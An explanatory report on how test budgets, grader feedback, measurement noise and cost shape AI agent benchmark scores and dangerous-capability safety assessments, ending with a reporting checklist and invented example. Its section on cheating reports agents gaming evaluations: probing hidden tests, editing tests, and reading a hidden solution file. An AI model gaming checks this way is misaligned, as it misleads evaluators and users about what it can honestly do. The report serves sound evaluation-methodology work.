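A test with a large budget can credit an agent with successes that no user would get. The agent may find the right answer only because a grader kept rejecting its wrong ones, or it may get credit for a good answer that it later replaced. A lucky measurement or a flaw in the test can also raise its score. All of these become more likely with more submissions or longer runs.

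### Searching against the grader

Suppose an agent gets oracle feedback on a multiple-choice question with five options. With one submission, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. With five, the agent can succeed by trying every option, even if it knows nothing about the subject. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions, so they left multiple-choice questions out of their version of Humanity's Last Exam. Guessing can still work on other questions. If an answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, an agent that guesses at random without repeating itself will find it within that limit in 99.9% of runs.

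Agents made most of their gains on that benchmark within about 13 submissions. Their first answers were right about 24% of the time, and with oracle feedback they eventually succeeded in about half of the runs. Some of that gain probably reflects better reasoning after a rejection. But someone who asks an expert question because they don't know the answer can't tell the agent which answers are wrong.

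A grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers causes a second problem. If it accepts each wrong answer with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

On Humanity's Last Exam, p was about 0.05%, which gives 0.5% for ten wrong answers and 5% for a hundred. If p were 1%, these figures would be 10% and 63%. A grader that is good enough for one submission may therefore be far too lenient for a hundred. (This particular grader also rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, so its mistakes probably lowered the scores more than they raised them.)

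Oracle feedback is realistic when the user can run the same check as the grader, as with formal proofs. A proof that passes after 500 failed attempts is as good as one that passes on the first attempt, as long as the formal statement matches what the mathematician wanted to prove.

Software is a mixed case because a programmer can run a project's existing tests as often as they like, but usually has no access to the tests an evaluator has written for a new feature. If the grader reports the results of those hidden tests after every submission, the agent can keep revising its program until it passes. Passing is then weaker evidence that the program works in other situations.

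### Best, first and last submissions

McFadyen and colleagues reported how scores in their no-feedback runs changed when they counted the first or last submission instead of the best. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where later answers often seemed worse, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro. The SWE-Bench Pro result can only be true of the last submission, because success in the same runs rose by 12.7 points between the first submission and the best. A user who takes the agent's first version of a code change therefore misses the improvement they would get by waiting for it to finish.

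The scoring rule didn't change the study's conclusions about serial and parallel allocation. It mainly matters when someone reads the score as the chance that a user will get a correct result.

### Picking the luckiest measurement

In many long tasks, an agent tries to make a program faster or a model more accurate, and the measurements vary by chance. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, and its timings have a standard deviation of one second. An agent submits ten new versions that run at the same speed as the original. The fastest of the ten timings will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, or about 98.5 seconds. With 100 versions, the error grows to 2.51 standard deviations, and the agent will seem to have made the program 2.5% faster.

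Real differences between versions reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the true times have standard deviation τ and the measurement error has standard deviation σ, the best of N versions will appear to beat the average by

a_N × √(τ² + σ²),

where a_N is the same multiple as before. On average, only a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that advantage is real. If τ and σ are both one second, the best of ten will appear 2.2 seconds faster than average but will really be about 1.1 seconds faster.

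The remedy is to choose a version, discard the measurements that led to the choice, and measure that version again. One new timing is correct on average but has an error of about a second. The average of 40 new timings has a standard error of 1/√40, or 0.16 seconds. METR's reruns on the NanoGPT speedrun did this and eliminated two models' apparent gains. If the variation comes from the choice of test cases, the evaluator needs new cases, because rerunning the old ones would repeat the same error.

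Noisy grading may also explain part of the HealthBench result. Measured against grades from two stronger models, the grader's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. Agents made about three submissions per run in the sample that McFadyen and colleagues checked. If the errors were independent, the best of three equally good answers would score about 0.2 too high on average. The errors cluster on certain questions, so the inflation is probably smaller. Even so, some answers may have seemed to get worse only because an earlier one was graded too high.

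Developers can make the same mistake when they run a benchmark several times and publish the best result. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) found that many published agent scores were higher than the best of five attempts to reproduce them. If the published scores had come from ordinary runs under the same conditions, only about one in six should have been that high. But the paper also found bugs and inconsistent test procedures, so publishing the best run is only one possible explanation.

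### More chances to cheat

More time and more submissions give an agent more chances to find a flaw in the test. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Some of Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests, which an agent limited to one submission could not have done.

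Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how these runs were scored. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable. The higher one includes tasks that Sol didn't properly do, and the lower one may exclude tasks that it could have done honestly.

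More than one model cheats. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. Desai and colleagues found that agents took at least one step towards cheating in 13.8% of SWE-Marathon runs, and that the finished work contained a clear attempt to bypass the tests in 10.2%. The second rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

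Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had another agent look for ways to cheat on it, and they blocked and checked for cheating during and after the runs. They identified 132 bypasses, none of which earned a pass. Without these defences, the bypasses could have raised the overall success rate by up to ten percentage points. The audit can miss cheating that leaves no trace, so the true rate of cheating may be higher.

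*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on cheating and budgets. It changes the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and tells agents to follow the instructions. An agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them.

Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and raised the cheating rate on one set of impossible versions from 33% to 38%. Extra submissions can therefore increase both honest success and cheating, although the cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't show how often agents would cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists.

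Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A harness that doesn't let an agent stop may therefore encourage cheating, especially on tasks the agent can't solve.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The models remembered earlier games, and the solution was hidden in a file they could find. They often cheated for the first time only after several games, and then almost always cheated again. Two other models never cheated in this test. A one-game test would have missed much of this cheating.

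Some increase over ten games is inevitable, since an agent with a constant 5% chance of cheating in each game would have a 40% chance of cheating at least once in ten. The repeated cheating suggests another cause as well, probably that an agent remembers where the file is after finding it.

Other studies vary the length of the task instead of the budget. *SpecBench* (2026) found that its measure of cheating grew with the size of the program an agent had to build. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that cheating generally became more common as tasks gained steps, with a sharp rise at the fifth step. That step is the first with a check that the agent can't run itself, so the rise may be due more to hidden criteria than to length.

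Harder tasks may also lead to more cheating, but the evidence conflicts. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as games got harder. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because agents need to understand a program before they can cheat on its tests. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, and they can be stuck for longer in a long run.

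None of these experiments gave the same agents the same tasks under several token or time limits and counted the cheating at each limit. Until someone does, a capability curve that rises with budget needs to be checked for cheating. Suppose honest success levels off at 50% after two hours, and each unfinished run then has a 2% chance per hour of finding a loophole. After another 20 hours, a third of those runs will have found one. If the cheating goes undetected, the measured success rate will rise to 67%, although the agent has solved no more tasks honestly.

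### Do longer runs do worse?

Desai and colleagues ranked the SWE-Marathon runs on each task by the number of tokens they used. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. Each group contained about 260 runs, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Even a much larger difference in success rate between shorter and longer runs wouldn't show that extra budget lowers success, because successful runs tend to end sooner. Suppose an agent makes ten runs with a cap of 10 million tokens. Six succeed, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 million tokens, and four fail at the cap. The five shortest runs all succeeded, but only one of the five longest did. Yet cutting the cap to 5 million would lower the success rate from 60% to 50%.

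The ranking also mixes models and harnesses that differ greatly in their typical token use, so differences between the groups partly reflect differences between agents. On one task, rewriting robotics software, failed runs used four times as many tokens as successful ones, while on another task they used nearly the same number.

Bai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by ranking four runs of the same model on the same problem by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. But all four runs had the same budget, and an early mistake could have made a run both longer and less likely to succeed.

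There is better evidence that agents waste much of a long run. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files. In SWE-Marathon, 32% of Terminus 2's tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call, and one run made 877 identical calls in a row. Claude Code succeeded in 41.9% of the runs with the shortest stretches of repeated calls and 3.2% of those with the longest. The repetition may be a symptom of being stuck rather than the cause of failure, but it still uses up the budget.

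To find out whether more time helps or hurts, an evaluator has to vary the limit and score the final result, because a capability curve based on the best submission can never fall and so can't show harm. The OWE-Bench experiments, which used this method, suggest that more time usually helps an agent that still has work to do but can also let it spoil a good result, as Opus 5.5 did with its finished memory-page solutions.

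### Should a score account for cost?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that reporting accuracy without cost can mislead researchers about why an agent succeeds. They compared three complex agents with simple baselines on HumanEval. One baseline, called "warming", ran the same model up to five times, making its output more random after each failed attempt. It stopped when an answer passed the problem's example tests.

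The best complex agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Two of the complex agents cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Their developers had credited the high scores to techniques such as reflecting on mistakes or exploring several solutions, but hadn't ruled out that the agents did well simply because they made more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to control for cost even if they care only about finding better designs.

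A company choosing an agent has a more direct reason to care about cost, and its test should match how it will use the agent. NovelQA, for example, asks many questions about a novel at once, so a model that reads the whole book processes it only once. Kapoor and colleagues found that looking up relevant passages was about as accurate as reading the whole book and cost half as much on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much when users asked their questions one at a time. They recommend publishing token counts along with prices, so that buyers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

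Safety tests are often meant instead to find out what an agent could do at any cost someone might plausibly pay. Retrying may reveal nothing about how well an agent is designed, but an attacker who breaks into a network on the hundredth attempt has still broken in. Cost still matters because it affects how many people could do the same. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets show what well-funded actors could achieve, while results at small budgets show what people with fewer resources could achieve.

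| Purpose | Most useful result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Improving agent design | Accuracy at equal cost, compared with simple retries | The new design helps beyond the extra spending |
| Choosing an agent for a job | The result a user would receive, with its full cost | The agent is worth using for this job at this price |
| Assessing a dangerous ability | The best confirmed result at a budget an attacker could afford | The agent can do this with that much money and feedback |

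The safety argument justifies counting successes that require a large budget, but not false successes, such as a lucky timing result or a wrong answer that the grader accepted. An agent that cheats by stealing the answers to a programming test hasn't shown that it can write the program, but it may have shown that it can break into a protected system. An evaluator should record that as evidence of a different ability.

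## What budget should a safety assessment use and report?

A developer may cite a low score on a hacking test as evidence that a model is safe to release. Too small a budget does the most harm in this case, because it makes the model look safer than it is. If the score is still rising when the test stops, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the developer adds safeguards only when the success rate is above 20%, the smaller test would lead it to release the model without them.

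A high score can be conclusive even on a small budget. If an agent breaks into a test network with 2 million tokens and without cheating, the evaluator knows that the model can do it. An evaluator can therefore start with a small budget, stop as soon as the result is bad enough to require safeguards, and move to more expensive runs only if the result is reassuring.

### Whose budget?

McFadyen and colleagues recommend choosing the test's conditions to fit the deployment or the kind of attacker it is about. There are at least four candidates:

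| Budget | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user's | Cheap, and close to what most people will see | Misses the few people who spend far more |
| A well-resourced misuser's | Fits the threat | Someone has to guess it, and it may be too large to test |
| The developer's own | Covers risks from AI doing AI research | Outsiders may not know it or be able to afford it |
| Wherever the curve flattens | Needs no guess about who will use the model | May lie beyond any realistic budget |

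An ordinary user's budget is a poor basis for ruling out misuse. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million is a determined attacker, it has 100 determined attackers.

A misuser's budget can be very large. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and its example of a threatening team has millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. At $10 for a run of 50 million tokens, $1 million would buy 100,000 runs, though the team would also have to pay for staff and equipment. No evaluator will do 100,000 runs of every task.

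Developers may spend even more on their own work. Another threshold in the policy applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". If that means up to five times the human cost, a model could spend $15,000 on computation for a job that takes a $150-an-hour engineer 20 hours. The threshold applies to a whole workforce rather than single jobs, but the example shows that a $10 run gives little evidence about whether models meet it.

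Raising the budget until scores level off avoids these guesses. According to METR, a score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off early. But the scores of all ten models in AISI's capture-the-flag tests were still rising at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

The most sensible rule probably combines the last three. An evaluator should work out what the relevant attacker or developer could spend, then test up to that budget or to a well-established plateau, whichever comes first. If the evaluator can reach neither, the result is a lower bound, and the developer needs some other argument for safety.

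### What long tests cost

Cost is a weak reason to set a small budget for cyber tasks. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and paid under $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, running 71 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,100.

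Longer tasks can cost more. One of Epoch AI's MirrorCode runs cost $2,600, and at that price, running 20 such tasks ten times each would cost $520,000.

AISI suggests saving money by looking at the cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular that divides the total cost of all runs by the number that succeed. It should be high at very small budgets, because almost no runs succeed, and rise again at very large ones, because runs that won't succeed keep spending money. Successes are cheapest at a budget in between.

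That budget can be much too small for a safety test. The model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million. If cost is proportional to the token limit, and the runs cost $0.40 and $10, each success costs $8 at the smaller budget and $33 at the larger. The cheapest successes come from the easiest tasks, but a safety assessment is mostly about the hard ones.

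### Finding the minimum informative budget

AISI is working on a definition of "minimum informative budgets", based on whether a model's reach (the share of tasks it solves at least twice) has stopped rising with more computation. An evaluator could test for such a budget as follows:

1. Start from a budget known to be enough for some tasks of similar length. For tasks that take an expert 20 hours, 30 million tokens is a reasonable guess, because no model completed The Last Ones with less.
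2. Do several runs of every task with a cap at least four times as large.
3. Count the tasks within reach at each doubling, using the same number of runs each time.
4. If the last two doublings added no tasks, take the budget where the count stopped rising. Otherwise, raise the cap and continue.

The count may also be flat because the model has solved every task, which means the suite is too easy. Or the agents may have quit, in which case the harness needs changing before anyone raises the budget. If the agents plan around their stated limit, each budget also needs its own runs.

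The number of runs matters too. Suppose a larger budget raises the chance of success on a task from zero to 10%. With five runs, the chance of seeing at least two successes is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 8%.

With 20 runs it is 61%. Five runs per task can therefore show that common successes have stopped appearing, but will usually miss rare ones. A rare success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

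The minimum informative budget also depends on the model and the tasks, so a budget that was enough for last year's model may be too small for its successor.

### How quickly does an assessment go out of date?

If a test covers ten times as many tokens as an attacker can afford today, falling prices will gradually use up that margin. For a margin of m and a price that falls by a factor of f each year, it lasts

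log m / log f years.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general AI index has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. A weighted average that excludes the score range affected by one very expensive early model is 27-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in price | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|
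| 3-fold (made up for comparison) | 2.1 years |
| 27-fold | 8 months |
| 73-fold | 6 months |

The faster rates describe the price of the cheapest model that can reach a given score, which may be a different model each year. They help in judging how soon an ability will become widely affordable. They would greatly exaggerate how fast an assessment of a single model goes out of date, because the price of running the same model usually falls much more slowly.

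A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers if a later test goes badly, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Models with public weights therefore need a wider margin from the start, since people will still be running them when computation is cheaper and harnesses are better.

### What Brown and the EU Code ask for

Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, argues in his 2026 ICML talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks hide both capability and safety-relevant trends. He proposes publishing performance as a curve against compute. He also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks (their rules for handling dangerous abilities) to account for realistic high-compute use.

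The horizontal axis of such a curve could be tokens, cost or time. For a safety decision, cost is the easiest to compare with what an attacker could spend, but evaluators should report token counts too. Brown's second proposal is harder to carry out because someone has to decide what "realistic" means for each threat.

The EU has gone some way towards requiring this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Several of its provisions concern budgets:

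| Provision | What developers must do |
|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2 | Minimise the risk of underestimating the model, for example by adapting test-time compute, and at least match what relevant misusers could get out of it |
| Appendix 3.4 | Give evaluators enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and reruns |
| Measure 4.1 | Include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and later improvements |
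| Measure 7.3 | Report how they elicited and scored the model, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
| Measure 7.6 | Update the report if more inference compute materially changes the model's capabilities, and usually every six months for their most capable models |

None of these provisions sets a number of tokens or repeats. The words "adequate" and "sufficiently long" leave the choice to the developer. This is reasonable because the right budget varies so much, but it makes it hard to say when a test was too short. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers don't have to identify when they stop testing as a decision they made. She proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible without dictating them.

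Another provision lets a developer skip outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which depends partly on the new model scoring no higher on lightweight benchmarks. With a small budget, these benchmarks could miss a real difference, because two models can score the same on short tests and differ greatly on long ones. On OWE-Bench, even the top-scoring model changed with the time limit. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, but it may not know about a difference on long tasks unless it does the long runs.

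The EU's AI Office can now check some of this. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office could easily also ask for the token limit and the reason for choosing it.

### What companies disclose

Many companies say they intend not to underestimate their models' capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full capability elicitation as an element that company policies share. But an outsider can't tell from a stated intention whether the agent had two million tokens or two billion.

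Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet describe in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. An older version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release with ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Neither approach sets a budget, but a strong argument that relies on a low score should have to state one.

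Some documents published with new models mention budgets. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' reports with the EU Code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found flexible token limits in the cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These details help, but readers also need the actual limits and the share of runs that reached them.

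Academic work has the same gap. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi of well-known papers on agent benchmarks. The papers disclosed inference costs "in essentially no form".

### Do training-compute thresholds still work?

The AI Act uses training compute, rather than test scores, to decide which models need the closest scrutiny. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold works best if a model's abilities are mostly settled by the end of training.

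The philosopher Toby Ord questioned that assumption in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If a company can improve a model's results by using more compute each time it runs, training compute becomes a worse guide to what the model can do. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* adds that companies could also use a lot of inference to train better models, and that policymakers might then know less about the most advanced ones. That is another reason to include the developer's own budget in a safety assessment.

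Ruiloba Portilla used published benchmark results to test Ord's concern and found that thresholds are still useful. Models trained with more computation scored higher at any given number of tokens, and extra tokens eventually stopped helping. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ operations reached with 111,300 tokens.

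He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. At that rate, making up for a thousandfold reduction in training would take about 3,000 times as many tokens. He doubts that the rate would hold that far, because the gains level off first.

This evidence is weaker for agents. The results come largely from sets of questions, and each point on his curves averages the best models at that level of token use, so the curves don't show how a given model improves as its budget grows. AISI's cyber tests followed the same models as their budgets grew, and performance had not levelled off by 50 million tokens.

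Better training methods cause a separate problem for thresholds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The 10²⁶ figure was the reporting threshold in a US executive order revoked in 2025. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls this disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that the most capable Claude models may still have used more.

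The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover more of these models, but it may come to cover too many. The lead drafters of the European Commission's chapter expected its strictest rules to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and they warn that hundreds of models may cross the threshold within a few years.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to do tasks. It also doesn't depend on the inference budget, so a single loss figure can't show how a model's score changes with that budget.

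Training compute and loss can still help regulators decide which models to test, but they can't replace a test or show how long it should last.

### Can any test be long enough?

When an evaluator finds no successes at 50 million tokens, someone can always ask for a test at 500 million, and then 5 billion. If evaluators had to meet every such request, they could never show that any model is safe, and they might spend money on longer runs when more tasks or stronger safeguards would be a better use of it.

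Stating the limits of a safety claim avoids endless demands for more testing. A test can support the claim that an attacker with $100 per target would rarely succeed with today's tools, even though no finite test can show that a model will never break into a certain kind of network. Critics can dispute the $100 or the tools, but they have to give a reason.

The developer can also state its **margin**. If scores rise by g points for every tenfold increase in budget, a model with a score of s would reach a threshold of T after the budget had grown by a factor of

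10^((T − s) / g).

If a model scores 10% and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in budget, it would need 1,000 times the budget to reach a threshold of 40%. If it gains 20 points, it would need only about 32 times the budget. These margins assume that the trend continues, which is more plausible for an average over many tasks than for one especially dangerous task, whose own curve may be steep.

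A forecast should come with an uncertainty interval. Forecasts are still poor for tasks that an agent has never solved, so on their own they are weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

Retesting accounts for changes that nobody can forecast, such as a better harness. The European Commission's chapter also requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold. A fall in token prices is an obvious condition to include because anyone can check it.

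If these replies still leave too much doubt, the developer has to stop relying on the model's inability to cause harm. It could restrict access, monitor use for attacks or limit how much computation each customer can buy. A spending limit makes the tested budget more relevant. However, attackers may get around it by opening many accounts, and it has no effect once the weights are public.

### A reporting list, with an example

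AISI asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports the tokens and money that runs used as well as the maximum allowed, since many runs stop early. The table combines these with the other details needed for a safety decision, using example values for an invented suite of 20-hour tasks and an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens.

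| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision rule | An attacker with $100 per target would succeed on fewer than 40% of such tasks. At 40%, the developer adds safeguards. |
| Tasks | 30 network attacks that take an expert about 20 hours each (12 timed, 18 estimated) |
| Model and harness | Exact versions, with the model's refusals switched off and older history summarised |
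| Limits | 500 million tokens ($100) and 72 hours per run, both shown to the agent |
| Submissions and feedback | Unlimited tries, and the agent can see whether the attack worked |
| Repeats | Five independent runs per task, 150 in total |
| Actual use | 54.5 billion tokens, or $10,900 |
| How runs ended | 24 succeeded, 84 reached the token limit and the agent stopped 42 |
| Success rate | 16% (95% interval for similar tasks: 5% to 27%) |
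| Tasks with at least one success | 8 of 30, at a cost of up to $500 per task |
| Check for false successes | Two people read the records of all 24 successes and found no cheating |
| When to retest | After six months, when a better harness appears, or when $100 buys a billion tokens |

The evaluator should publish the curve as well:

| Tokens per run | Success rate | Tasks within reach |
|---|---|---|
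| 31 million | 2% | 1 |
| 62 million | 4% | 2 |
| 125 million | 8% | 3 |
| 250 million | 12% | 5 |
| 500 million | 16% | 7 |

The result supports the claim about an attacker with $100 per target. But reach is still rising, so the evaluator hasn't found a minimum informative budget. Each of the last two doublings added four points. If that continued, the score would reach 40% after six more doublings, at $6,400 per run. If the true rate is already 27%, the top of the interval, reaching 40% would take just over three doublings, or about $950 per run. So the developer can't use this test to rule out a 40% score for an attacker with $1,000 per target.
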